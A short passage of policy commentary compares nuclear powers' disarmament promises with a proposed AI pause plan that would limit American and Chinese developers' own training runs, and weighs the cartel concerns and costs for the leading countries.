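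The nuclear powers at least promised to pursue disarmament, though many countries complain that they have done too little. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the suppliers' own training runs. The pause plan includes such a limit, which would apply to American and Chinese developers alike. Buyers would have less reason to call the suppliers a cartel, but the countries that lead in AI would have to give up the most.
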